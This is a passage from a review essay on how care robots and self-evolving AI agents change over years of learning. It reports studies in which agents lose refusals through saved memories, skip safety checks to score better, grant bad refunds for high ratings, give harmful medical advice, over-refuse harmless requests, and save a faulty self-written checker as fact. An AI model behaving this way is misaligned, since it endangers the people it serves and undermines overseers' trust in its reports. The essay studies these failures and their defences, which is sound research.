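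These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who tested the robot in the conditions it had practised in. Zhu and colleagues used real arms and more varied tasks, but they kept the cameras and workplace the same, so their high scores might also fall if a camera moved. A home is more like the changed conditions. If the woman moves her armchair and buys a new lamp in the fourth year, the robot may fail to bring her tea even if it still passes every test in the maker's flat.

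Replaying recordings from many homes and lighting conditions might help, but the maker would have to store more of what happens in people's homes. Lin and colleagues try to reduce the amount by using a model that predicts both the robot's next movements and what its cameras will see. The robot keeps only the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations per task and generates the rest, so it stores about 5% as much as it would with 50 complete demonstrations. Forgetting on the three suites was between 2 and 8 points.

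The invented recordings are not always right, however. When Lin and colleagues carried out the generated movements in a simulator, only 44% of the sequences completed the task. A second network that checks whether the movements match the predicted images raised this to 77% among the sequences it accepted, so the robot still practised some movements that would have failed. In a test with three tasks on a real robot, the method did better than an earlier method of the same kind.

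### From skills to safety limits

A success rate doesn't show how a robot does its task. The care robot might bring tea reliably for eight years while gradually learning to carry it faster past the woman's walking frame.

Many researchers study this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. To add a safety constraint, engineers also assign a cost C(s, a) to each action a in each situation s. They then require the robot's policy π to keep its expected total cost within a limit d:

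$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\, C(s_i,a_i)\right] \le d.$$

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. Because the limit applies to an average, frequent minor harm and rare serious harm can both satisfy it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 a day, ignoring the discount. A robot that bumps into the woman on one day in ten, at a cost of 1, satisfies it. So does a robot that breaks her hip on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years, at a cost of 100.

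In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) extend this definition to robots that learn a series of tasks. The robot must stay within the cost limit on its current task and every earlier one, while performing the earlier tasks almost as well as before. They built three simulated tests. In two, a running robot must obey a speed limit while it repeatedly loses and regains legs. In the third, a robot arm turns off a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with a mug of coffee in the way. The cost is the angle at which the mug tilts.

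They also proposed two algorithms based on EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, so that the robot learns to avoid dangerous actions, and then protects the weights that matter for what it has learned. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) does not change the reward. It gives less protection to weights that were important when the robot incurred high costs, on the theory that the robot should be free to forget unsafe behaviour.

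Safe EWC worked fairly well in the running tests, which were easier than the test with the mug. With the two-legged runner, its total cost was 393, compared with 6,294 for CF-EWC and 7,368 for PPO, a standard learning method without any safety mechanism. Its reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO, which has a safety constraint but no protection against forgetting | 85% | 68,818 |
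| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 126,259 |

The costs varied greatly between tasks and runs, so the small difference between PPO and CF-EWC means little. Neither proposed algorithm solved the problem. Safe EWC spilled less coffee but seldom completed its tasks, while CF-EWC completed most of them but became no safer. Letting a robot forget a dangerous movement does not teach it a safe one, and the robot may relearn the dangerous movement if that movement earns more reward.

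The mug test also gives the clearest evidence that a robot can forget a safety limit. When CPO moved from the tap to the button, its violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They rose again when it later returned to the button. Safe EWC avoided these increases, but its robot hardly did anything, so it had few chances to knock over the mug.

Coursey and colleagues gave the algorithms a signal when each new task began, and the changes were abrupt. A resident's eyesight or balance usually worsens without such a signal. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to be easier for robots to adapt to but harder to detect. A method like EWC, which stores the important weights at the end of each task, would have no signal for when to store them.

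### What a proof can guarantee about an update

Engineers can forbid any change that might make the robot unsafe, instead of penalising risky changes. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this by calculating a safe range for every weight before the robot learns its next task.

1. Engineers label an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. They then list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions available there.
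2. Starting from a policy that is already safe, the method searches for the largest range around each weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}} \pm \alpha_i$, for which it can prove that the robot will still choose a safe action in every listed state.
3. The robot trains on the new task. After each step, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

The network gives each action a probability, and the robot takes the most probable one. The proof requires the probabilities of the m safe actions in a state to add up to more than m/(1 + m). With three safe actions, for instance, the total must be more than 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + m), and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + m), so the most probable action is safe. If this condition holds in every listed state for every permitted combination of weights, no update within the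 ranges can make the robot choose an unsafe action on the old task.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every listed state has at least one safe action, that the original policy satisfies the condition, and that the robot always takes its most probable action. The unsafe actions must also be labeled correctly, or the method will preserve the labeling errors.

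Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, with ten runs for each setting. In one world, the robot learns to cross a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares with holes in the ice, and then learns a new arrangement of holes. After ordinary training on the new lake, it avoided the old lake's holes in only 10% of cases and never reached the goal there. With EWC, it avoided them in 60% of cases and reached the goal in 30%. With SafeAdapt, it always avoided them and reached the goal in 90%. All three methods learned the new lake perfectly. SafeAdapt also remained safe on larger lakes, but did slightly worse on the new task when the lake was 8 × 8 squares.

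The guarantee covers only the old task. The robot can still fall into holes on the new lake, and the permitted ranges may contain no policy that can do the new task. The guarantee is also hard to obtain in practice, because engineers can list every dangerous square on a small grid but not every camera image in which a hot pan might be too close to somebody's arm. The proof method used in the experiments also gives looser bounds for deeper networks, which would leave a large robot model less room to learn.

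A perfect guarantee of this kind would mean that the care robot still avoided the dangers its maker listed in the first year. But the man who takes over the flat has had a stroke, and he may walk so slowly that a speed that was safe around the woman is dangerous around him.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that safety constraints should change with the conditions while the broader goals, such as avoiding collisions, stay the same. His method, LILAC+, predicts coming changes and tightens the constraints beforehand. It also tracks how much of the cost limit d remains:

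$$B_t = d - \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} c_\tau,$$

where $c_\tau$ is the cost at step τ. In the simplest version, the robot may spend up to $B_t/N_t$ on its next action, where $N_t$ is the number of steps left. If it starts with a budget of 10 for 100 steps, it may spend 0.1 on the first. If it has used up 8 by the halfway point, it has 2 left for 50 steps and may spend only 0.04 on the next. LILAC+ lowers this further when it predicts higher risk or expects conditions to change faster than the robot can adapt.

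Tomashevskiy tested the method in a simulated driving task, where it led to fewer violations than fixed constraints did. Its guarantees depend on recognising the conditions correctly and on having a safe action available. The program could read conditions such as traffic density from the simulator, but a home robot would have to work out for itself that a new resident is unsteady on his feet.

### What this means for years of use

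These experiments were short. The main tests of vision-language-action models had ten tasks in a sequence, the safety benchmark had at most eight phases, and its longest training runs took 12 to 14 hours. SafeAdapt covered a single change of task. If the care robot receives three fleet updates a year, it will have had 24 after eight years, not counting anything it learns in the flat. If each update lowered its success rate at some old task by 1% of its current value, a ten-task experiment could easily miss the loss, but after 24 updates the robot would have only 79% of its original success rate (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79).

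Even so, the results weaken the claim that a robot must stop learning to keep its skills. With enough old data and suitable settings, robots learned new tasks and remained good at the old ones. Engineers chose the tasks, stored the data and corrected the settings. This fits the view that learning may continue under human control, but it fits equally well with settling behaviour before use, since the maker could retrain the robot between releases. The experiments do not support letting a robot update its own weights in the flat without anyone checking.

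The evidence favours settling more of the safety limits in advance. No method in the mug test both protected the mug and reliably did the work, and the only proof applies to small worlds with known dangers. To avoid relying on what the network retains, a maker can add a separate controller that blocks unsafe movements, such as carrying hot drinks above a certain speed. Anisimov and colleagues point out that such a controller may hide the robot's own loss of safe behaviour, so someone should also record how often it intervenes. The maker would still have to change the speed limit for the new resident.

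These experiments give the least support to the view that robots should keep learning moral norms, since none of them taught a robot any norms. A norm such as knocking applies across many tasks, as the rule about the mug did, so a robot might lose it when it learns something unrelated. To prevent this, people would probably have to choose examples of the norm for the robot to replay, which would make the robot depend on people more than supporters of this view hope.

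Forgetting is also only part of what can go wrong. The care robot that stopped giving the second tablet reminder can still give one if asked, so a skills test would show no forgetting.

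## Whether experience weakens an AI agent's refusal to do harm

A robot may keep all its skills and still become more willing to use them dangerously. Most of the evidence on this comes from self-evolving agents, which are software agents that use experience to change their own weights, memory, tools or procedures. They usually run on language models and do tasks such as writing code, browsing the web and answering email. None of the three main studies used a physical robot.

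### From software agents to robots

The studies matter for robots because language models now plan some robots' actions and manage their memory. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a system whose long-term memory consists of text files in a format taken from OpenClaw, a software assistant. A language model reads the relevant notes, checks what the robot can currently see and requests actions. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model also writes the robot's control programs. The model's weights never change, and what it learns is saved in notes and a store of programs that have worked. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, Θ is fixed and the harness H changes, as in most of the agents discussed here. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) already lists the gradual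 loss of safe behaviour through self-evolution among the risks of robots with memory and tools.

Findings about software agents only partly apply to robots, because robots can have safeguards that software agents lack. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) sets out a design in which hard limits on force and speed, protective stops and permissions sit below the language model, so a model that has become reckless still can't make the arm move too fast. But these limits do little when a dangerous act looks like an ordinary movement, such as handing someone more painkillers than is safe.

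Most of the tests also use explicit requests to do something harmful, which the woman in the flat would seldom make. The longest test covers hundreds of tasks, but a care robot might do that many in a few weeks.

### How a safety check can disappear

Suppose the care robot fetches painkillers when the woman asks for them. Its maker has instructed it to first check when she last took one, and to refuse if that was too recent. The check takes half a minute, she grumbles about the wait, and about one request in 1,000 turns out to be too soon.

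The robot earns 1 point for each request it completes and loses 0.05 for each check, because of the delay. Over 1,000 requests, a robot that always checks completes 999 and scores 999 − 50 = 949 points. One that never checks scores 1,000, minus any penalty for the single dangerous dose. Never checking therefore scores higher if the penalty is less than 51 points, and there is no penalty if she falls ill two days later and nobody connects this with the robot. The robot also has a 74% chance of completing its first 300 requests without a case in which the check matters (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

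The robot can come to skip the check without calculating any of this. After each errand it saves a short note on what worked, leaving out the check because it made no difference. At the next request it retrieves the three most similar notes as examples for its language model. The maker's instruction is still in its files, but in every example the robot goes straight from the cabinet to the armchair without checking. One day the robot skips the check, the woman thanks it for being quick, and it records that in its notes.

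### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of deterioration in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps it follows).

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. All became less safe. The researchers also ran 200 steps of such training on two models with 7 billion weights each and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another model, which had taught itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

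Memory had a large effect even with fixed weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of programming problems for three rounds and saved strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in front of it, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests in which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The remaining quarter were neither refusals nor successes.)

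Shao and colleagues gave an agent a simulated customer-service job and tested it with the same ten queries after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. The logs make this explanation more convincing than the change in test results alone would. The size of the jump is uncertain, however, because a single answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points.

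The researchers also wrote 40 work histories by hand and gave them to seven leading models. In one history, a medical agent had succeeded by reassuring people. The agent then advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Several of the best models put past ratings ahead of the user's interests in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the histories. This shows that such a history can mislead a good model, but the test did not measure how often real work would produce one.

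The tool tests are harder to interpret because they have no before-and-after comparison. Agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier one, and eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases. In the workflow test, which does have a comparison, an agent revised its workflow over 20 rounds to get better at programming, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, favouring detail, but a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more harm.

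Two simple repairs helped somewhat, but neither restored the original level of safety. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### When all the experience is harmless

The customer-service agent learned from a bad decision, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that agents became less safe after doing only harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and five open models, all with fixed weights. Some agents received a fixed collection of notes from earlier tasks, while others kept adding notes as they worked. The agents retrieved three notes before each step.

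The household tests are the closest to robotics because the agents planned physical actions in a simulated home. They learned from 269 harmless tasks and then faced 269 hazardous ones. In one hazardous task, the agent was told to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. It retrieved advice to concentrate on the objects the task requires and to locate the target first, which is useful for almost any task but doesn't cover when to stop.

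The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful instructions the agent carries out, whether or not an attacker is involved. The middle column of figures below comes from a control in which the researchers removed the notes and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount.

| Model | Before learning | Longer instructions, no notes | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
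| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Every model became less safe with the notes. When the instructions were lengthened without adding the notes, each model's level of unsafe behavior stayed near or below where it started, so the length of the text does not explain the change. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect of the notes, because the researchers lengthened the instructions partly by elaborating the constraints in them, which may have made some agents more careful. The effect also varies between models, and for Qwen3-235B it amounts to about seven more hazardous tasks out of 269.

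To find the cause, three annotators examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these notes were records of carrying out tasks. Some described an action that is harmless in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. Others gave only a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object inside. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such records make an agent more likely to act and give it no examples of holding back. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine notes were less safe than those that retrieved one or three.

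Depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its plan correctly in 18% to 39% of the household cases. These agents may have been just as willing to do harm before they had the notes, but unable to produce a usable plan. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence. The practical danger is the same, but the remedy may differ, since these agents may never have had a reluctance that a reminder to refuse could restore.

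In the shorter runs, safety fell early and then levelled off without recovering. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, with a Qwen3 model on web tasks, the attack success rate rose slightly, from about 52% to just over 55%, but the agent was very unsafe to start with.

### The price of remembering refusals

A deployed agent also receives some harmful requests, and what it remembers about them affects how safely it acts later. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled what the agents remembered about them. When the notes recorded only successful completion of the harmful tasks, the agents kept becoming less safe. Adding records of refusals largely stopped the decline, even when the records of completion remained. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

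Over-refusal can be dangerous in a home. Suppose the woman makes 1,000 requests a year, five of them dangerous, and the robot refuses three of the five. With notes about refusals, it refuses all five, but also 4% of the other 995, or about 40 harmless requests. If one of these is for a jar on a high shelf, she may climb on a chair to get it herself. If the maker reports only the results for the five dangerous requests, the robot will appear to have improved, and the harmless requests it refused will go unreported.

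The result also raises a concern about the view that robots should keep learning moral norms, because a saved refusal teaches an agent only crudely what not to do. The agents remembered that they had refused, but evidently did not always learn which features of the request made refusal right.

### Whether the learning caused the failures

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues compare agents before and after they change without tracing particular failures to what the agents learned. A failure might be due to chance, since the same agent may act differently on a second attempt. *SEABench* therefore gives the same tests to each learning agent and to a copy that does not learn.

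The agents are personal assistants with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including email, health records and finances. They run on three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, whose weights stay fixed. In each of 48 sequences, an agent may change only one part of itself: its operating rules, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills. It first does five ordinary tasks and may update that part after feedback. The researchers then switch learning off and give it five safety tests, all of which it could complete safely.

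Learning made the agents more useful. They completed 47.2% of the final tests, compared with 35.7% for the copies that had not learned. They also failed 316 of the 720 tests on safety, while the copies failed none.

That contrast greatly overstates the average effect. The researchers started with tests that the copy had passed, then used a program to rewrite them and find versions on which the learning agent failed and the copy stayed safe. The copies' perfect record comes largely from this selection. A fairer comparison counts every version the program tried. On those, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). Even this may exaggerate the difference, because the program was still searching for tests that would separate the two. Das and colleagues compare the search to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. It shows that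 self-made updates can cause harm, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

These failures could plausibly happen in a home. Some agents treated a request for speed as standing permission to skip confirmation. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when the caller asked, though it should have hidden them by default. Tools and skills produced failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for operating rules and 37% for memory.

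Comparing the two agents still does not show which update caused a failure. An AI judge (Kimi K2.5 again) decided whether a failure could be attributed to something the agent had learned, but the two agents differed in everything learned during the sequence. Das and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the cause precisely would require comparing agents that differ in only one update. For the painkillers, that would mean deleting one note at a time and seeing when the check returns.

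### Success at the job as a new training objective

These results fit a more general argument in the essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*. Before release, a company can choose its model's training data and include enough examples of good behaviour. If the model keeps learning on the job, its new training data comes from that work, and by default nobody selects it with the model's values in mind. Learning on the job is then another phase of training, with a different objective of doing the job well. Over time, this should shift the agent towards behaviour that meets that objective, whatever its earlier training aimed at.

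The essay compares this with how work changes people. Employees whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become more manipulative. Not every job would have this kind of effect on a person or an agent. A care robot that succeeded only when its resident was well would have a reason to keep checking the painkillers. But makers are more likely to count completed requests and complaints, because those are much easier to measure.

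*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states the argument more strongly: "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away." In its example, safety falls by 1% in each generation, a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. But the experiments don't support a constant rate. Safety fell gradually in the self-training models, suddenly in the customer-service agent, and early in the household agents before levelling off. We therefore can't use these results to calculate how safe a robot would be in its eighth year.

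### Bounded and readable updates

The danger depends partly on the kind of update. The essay calls updates unbounded if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its maker tested, and bounded otherwise. It also distinguishes updates that people can read from those they can't, and both distinctions are matters of degree.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The robot may choose a reminder time between six and ten and records its choice in a text file | Training may move each weight only within a small fixed range |
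| Unbounded | The robot may write and rewrite its own notes, rules and programs without limit | The robot retrains all its weights on whatever happens in the flat |

According to the essay, updates that are both unbounded and unreadable are by far the most dangerous. Someone can search text notes for bad lessons, or delete the whole memory if the robot has strayed too far. *Teach and Grow* (2026) similarly argues for readable memory in robots, which would let an operator correct a rule that the robot applies too widely or forbid a particular way of recovering from mistakes.

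But most of the failures in these studies came from readable updates. Zhao and colleagues' agents had fixed weights and notes that anyone could read. Each note was harmless, so a technician who read them one by one would have found nothing to delete. The painkiller notes are also harmless individually, and to spot the problem she would have to notice that none of them mentions the check. Limiting the number of notes doesn't help much, since three were enough to change the agents' behaviour. The maker needs to limit what the robot may do instead, for example by making the cabinet open only after the check.

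Checking an agent's reasoning before it acts can help catch harmful responses. Das and colleagues built a monitor to do this for Kimi K2.5. In a test on 192 cases, it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed rules or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools and skills, because the agent can reason sensibly and then use a faulty tool. Makers of robots that store their skills as programs would also have to inspect those programs.

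Because text is easy to copy, a bad lesson stored in readable memory could spread between connected robots, as Scheutz warns, even if nobody retrains a model.

### Learning that makes an agent safer

Experience can also make a robot more cautious. When one of Huang and colleagues' real robots bumped into a cabinet, the language model that programmed it added a check for free space before every turn of the base, without being asked to. A robot with fixed behaviour would have kept hitting the cabinet until its maker sent an update.

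Other researchers gather experience specifically for safety. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a method that stores safety lessons outside the model and later trains the model on them. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a system that keeps each safety rule inactive until the scene matches it exactly, to avoid over-refusal. A rule about fire, for instance, applies only when something flammable is next to a heat source. This should interfere less with ordinary requests than a general memory of having refused, but it depends on the robot recognising the objects correctly and on someone having anticipated the danger.

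The essay on continual learning lists faster correction as one expected benefit. If an agent misjudges a new situation, its maker could teach it the right response at once instead of waiting for the next release. The essay also says that a method that works well for teaching skills may work less well for teaching values.

The cabinet and painkiller cases suggest a reason for that caution. A robot's own sensors register a collision immediately. A skipped check usually has no visible result, and any harm comes later and may have several possible causes. Robots will probably learn caution most easily about dangers they can detect quickly, and somebody has to supply the feedback about the others.

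A robot agent can also save a faulty safeguard. In *SEAR* (2026), an agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The program reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent saved the program's verdict as a fact, which carried over to every later session. That run succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty checker. A care robot could similarly save a faulty test of whether the woman has taken her tablets and rely on it for years.

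### What a robot study would have to measure

An experiment on robots would have to separate the effects of learning from other changes in the home. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), for example, an email assistant worked through the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It committed more safety violations over time, but so did an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

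Their solution was to save copies of the memory at different stages and put the same questions to each copy with learning switched off, alongside an agent without memory. Unsafe responses that they could trace to memory still generally increased as the memory grew. The increase was steep in systems that searched their whole history and slight in one that used mainly recent entries. (Many of the questions came from a set chosen because it had caused failures before, so the rates do not show how common such failures are.)

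Researchers could do the same with a care robot. Every six months they would copy its memory, programs and weights into a test robot, then give the same requests to that robot and to one that had never learned. They would stage the dangerous requests with dummy tablets and a cold hob. For each request they would record whether the robot refused, tried and failed, or succeeded, because a robot that has only become more competent needs a different remedy from one that has stopped refusing. The tests would also need plenty of harmless requests to detect over-refusal. Researchers would need to record every movement that the lower-level safety controls blocked, because those controls can hide a loss of safe behaviour.

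The study would need about 1,140 independent dangerous requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous responses from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing both versions on the same requests might reduce this number. The study would also need several robots with the same starting point. In *SEAR*, two runs with identical set-ups ended 20.9 points apart, so deterioration in a single robot would prove little.

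As *Learning to Live* points out, replaying one robot's recordings to another cannot test how a robot's actions change what it later observes. If the robot stops checking the painkillers, the woman may start asking for them more often, and recordings made with a robot that always checked would not contain those requests. Some of the robots would therefore have to learn in real homes for years, with someone ready to intervene. Most robot benchmarks currently last seconds or minutes, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). In *Harness Robotic OS* (2026), which describes a four-legged inspection robot, a condition for enabling autonomous updates in production is dedicated testing of what updates improve, what they damage and whether rollback works.

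## What years of stored personal data do to the user

A care robot could keep all its skills, never skip a safety check, and still become unacceptable because of the data it has stored about the woman it serves. After five years, it has recorded her getting up more than 1,800 times. It uses those records to decide when to speak to her, what to offer her and what to do without asking.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what can go wrong. It draws on earlier research and three workshops, two of which included staged debates among experts. It explains how the risks arise but does not measure how often people are harmed.

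### How a robot builds a model of a person

Andriella and colleagues use the term customisation for when a user sets up a robot herself, for example by choosing its voice. In adaptation, the robot responds to the situation without keeping a record of any individual, for example by speaking louder when a kettle is boiling. In personalisation, it infers things about one person, stores them in a lasting user model and revises the model as it observes more. Many real robots combine all three.

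The robot builds its user model from the woman's behaviour, how well she manages a task, slowly changing facts such as her language, and what she tells it directly. From these it infers preferences (she dislikes a second tablet reminder), a profile (she is hard of hearing) and habits (she gets up at six). It then changes what it does, which is the only step she sees. If she hesitates before answering because she was slow to hear the question, the robot may record reluctance. In the first weeks, when it has few observations, it may fill the gaps with assumptions about women of seventy-nine.

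### When help replaces ability

In the first year, the robot tells the woman where her glasses are when she asks. Later it predicts when she will want them and brings them unasked, so she stops keeping track of them. Its records then show that she never looks for her own glasses, which it may take as a sign that she needs more help. As its predictions improve, it can act earlier, which leaves her fewer occasions to do things herself.

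Andriella and colleagues use "erosion of autonomy" for a user's loss of the ability to manage without the robot. They point out that the usual measures of success don't detect this loss, because a robot scores well if it saves the user effort and she seldom complains. To detect it, someone has to check what she can still do without the robot. They cite a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal, and warn that overworked staff can lose track of a patient's condition if they keep passing decisions to a robot.

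If she can no longer find the glasses herself in later years, the same help may support her autonomy by letting her read.

### How a robot's own data confirm its model

User models can also be biased. Some bias comes from stereotypes in the training data, and the robot's own choices may add more. Suppose that every afternoon the robot offers either to play music or to walk with the woman along the corridor, and that she would accept either offer 60% of the time. In the first month it makes each offer 15 times. By chance, she accepts music ten times and walks eight times.

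The robot divides the next month's 30 offers in proportion to the squares of those numbers, a simple way to favour whatever seems to work. The ratio is 100 to 64, which gives about 18 offers of music and 12 of a walk. The table continues the calculation in whole numbers, with her real preferences held constant.

| Month | Music offered | Music accepted | Walks offered | Walks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
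| 1 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 21 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 26 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

After five months, the robot has recorded its user accepting music 68 times and walks 22 times, which looks like a three-to-one preference. But she accepted 62% of the music offers and 55% of the walks, and most of the difference arises because the robot offered music nearly three times as often. The data seem to confirm the robot's model of her because the robot used that model to choose what to offer. The model predicts that she will usually accept music, and she does. She would usually have accepted walks too, but the robot has stopped offering them.

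Comparing rates instead of totals may not solve the problem. Suppose the robot always offers the activity with the higher acceptance rate. After the first month, music leads walks by 67% to 53%, so the robot offers only music from then on. The rate for music settles near its true value of 60%. The rate for walks stays at 53% because the robot no longer offers them, so music keeps its lead indefinitely.

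The mistake also becomes harder to undo. If she came to prefer walks in the third year, the robot would not detect this unless she told it. Meanwhile, she would lose strength from walking so seldom, and by the fourth year she may really refuse most walks. The robot's model would then be accurate, even though it began with two chance acceptances.

Andriella and colleagues note that such a robot is succeeding by its own measures, so people outside the system have to check what it no longer offers. They also recommend that robots keep exploring. If the robot reserved three offers a month for walks, it would collect 36 answers a year, enough to detect whether the user had begun to accept nearly all of them. Unpredictability can distress some people, including some autistic children, so Andriella and colleagues suggest introducing changes gradually and openly for these people. This is probably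 also wise with someone who has dementia. Exploration suits music and walks better than medication, where one wrong guess could hurt the user.

### Influence and trust

After years with one person, a robot has learned which approaches work on her. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), an interview with the robotics researcher Sharmita Dey, opens with an imagined care robot for 96-year-old Sally. The robot learns that she resists reminders unless it plays a favourite song first. If Sally wants to take her tablets, playing the song is considerate. But the robot's maker could also have it play the song before asking her to renew a subscription. Andriella and colleagues classify influence as manipulation when it exploits a person's thoughts or feelings mainly to serve the system's or designer's aims, rather than what that person would want on reflection.

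Engineers already build machines for long-term influence. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Losey and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) presents a controller for a vehicle that repeatedly meets the same person while merging lanes. The controller estimates how that person's beliefs about the vehicle are changing and plans its movements to balance long-run influence against trust, while still having to merge well each time. In tests that included human participants and a real vehicle, it performed about as well as controllers that keep their influence by being unpredictable, and users trusted it significantly more. Although the aim here is to merge, the result also means that a person's growing trust in a robot is poor evidence that the robot's influence serves her.

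Users' trust in a robot can rise or fall over time. Andriella and colleagues cite a study by van Maris and others in which participants trusted a robot more in later sessions. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 14 people aged 66 to 88, all living alone, spent 48 hours with a robot that prompted them to reflect but did not process what they said. They became slightly less anxious about robots, but their trust in robots' advice fell and their discomfort rose.

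Attachment to a robot could also make someone easier to influence. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 14 older adults who each had eight sessions with a humanoid Pepper robot over four weeks. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not change over time, whether or not the robot displayed emotions. The robot acted as a learning companion in scheduled sessions, so the study is weak evidence about a robot that has brought someone tea for years.

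Few studies last even four weeks. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review in which only 5 of 96 studies of people and robots included more than one interaction per user.

### When the profile stands in for the person

A robot's profile of its user can be accurate and still contribute to dehumanisation, which means treating someone as less than fully human. Suppose the profile correctly records that a woman eats little, walks slowly and refuses help on Tuesdays. In the first year, her carers know that she visits her husband's grave on Tuesdays. By the sixth year, those carers have left, and their replacements read the profile before they meet her. They plan around her weekly refusal, and it doesn't occur to any of them to ask her about it.

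The user's stored profile grows over the years, while fewer people remember what it leaves out. Andriella and colleagues add that isolated people may come to prefer a robot to human carers because the robot is never frustrated and always has time. They acknowledge that the argument for this risk is mostly conceptual, with little direct evidence from people who use robots. It has the weakest support of the risks they discuss, perhaps partly because researchers measure task success more often than whether the robot respected someone's dignity.

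### What a robot can store in one day

The AgiBot team's 24-hour test in *Learning to Live* gives an idea of how much such a robot can record. An A3 Ultra robot filmed an office building from 9 p.m. on 21 October 2026 to 9 p.m. the next day. Its camera covered desks, a meeting room, a pantry and other floors. Software selected 256 stretches of video for a language model to describe, and the finished memory kept 1,296 images. The memory format allows each image's record to list the people visible, the number of unrecognised faces, and the owner and current holder of registered objects.

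The robot's software could then name the colleague who received a particular cushion and the one who carried it into Room 805 about eleven minutes later. It could also name the first person it had identified arriving at the nearby desks and report that a visitor had come in just before 7 a.m. It answered six such questions three times each and scored 29.5 out of 30.

At the same rate, a home robot that deleted nothing would save about 3.8 million images in eight years. The AgiBot design allows for deletion. Each night it selects images to keep from each viewpoint, always including the earliest and the latest, to show how the place looked at different times. Because these criteria are meant to help answer later questions, the robot would be about as likely to keep a picture of the woman undressing as one of an empty chair.

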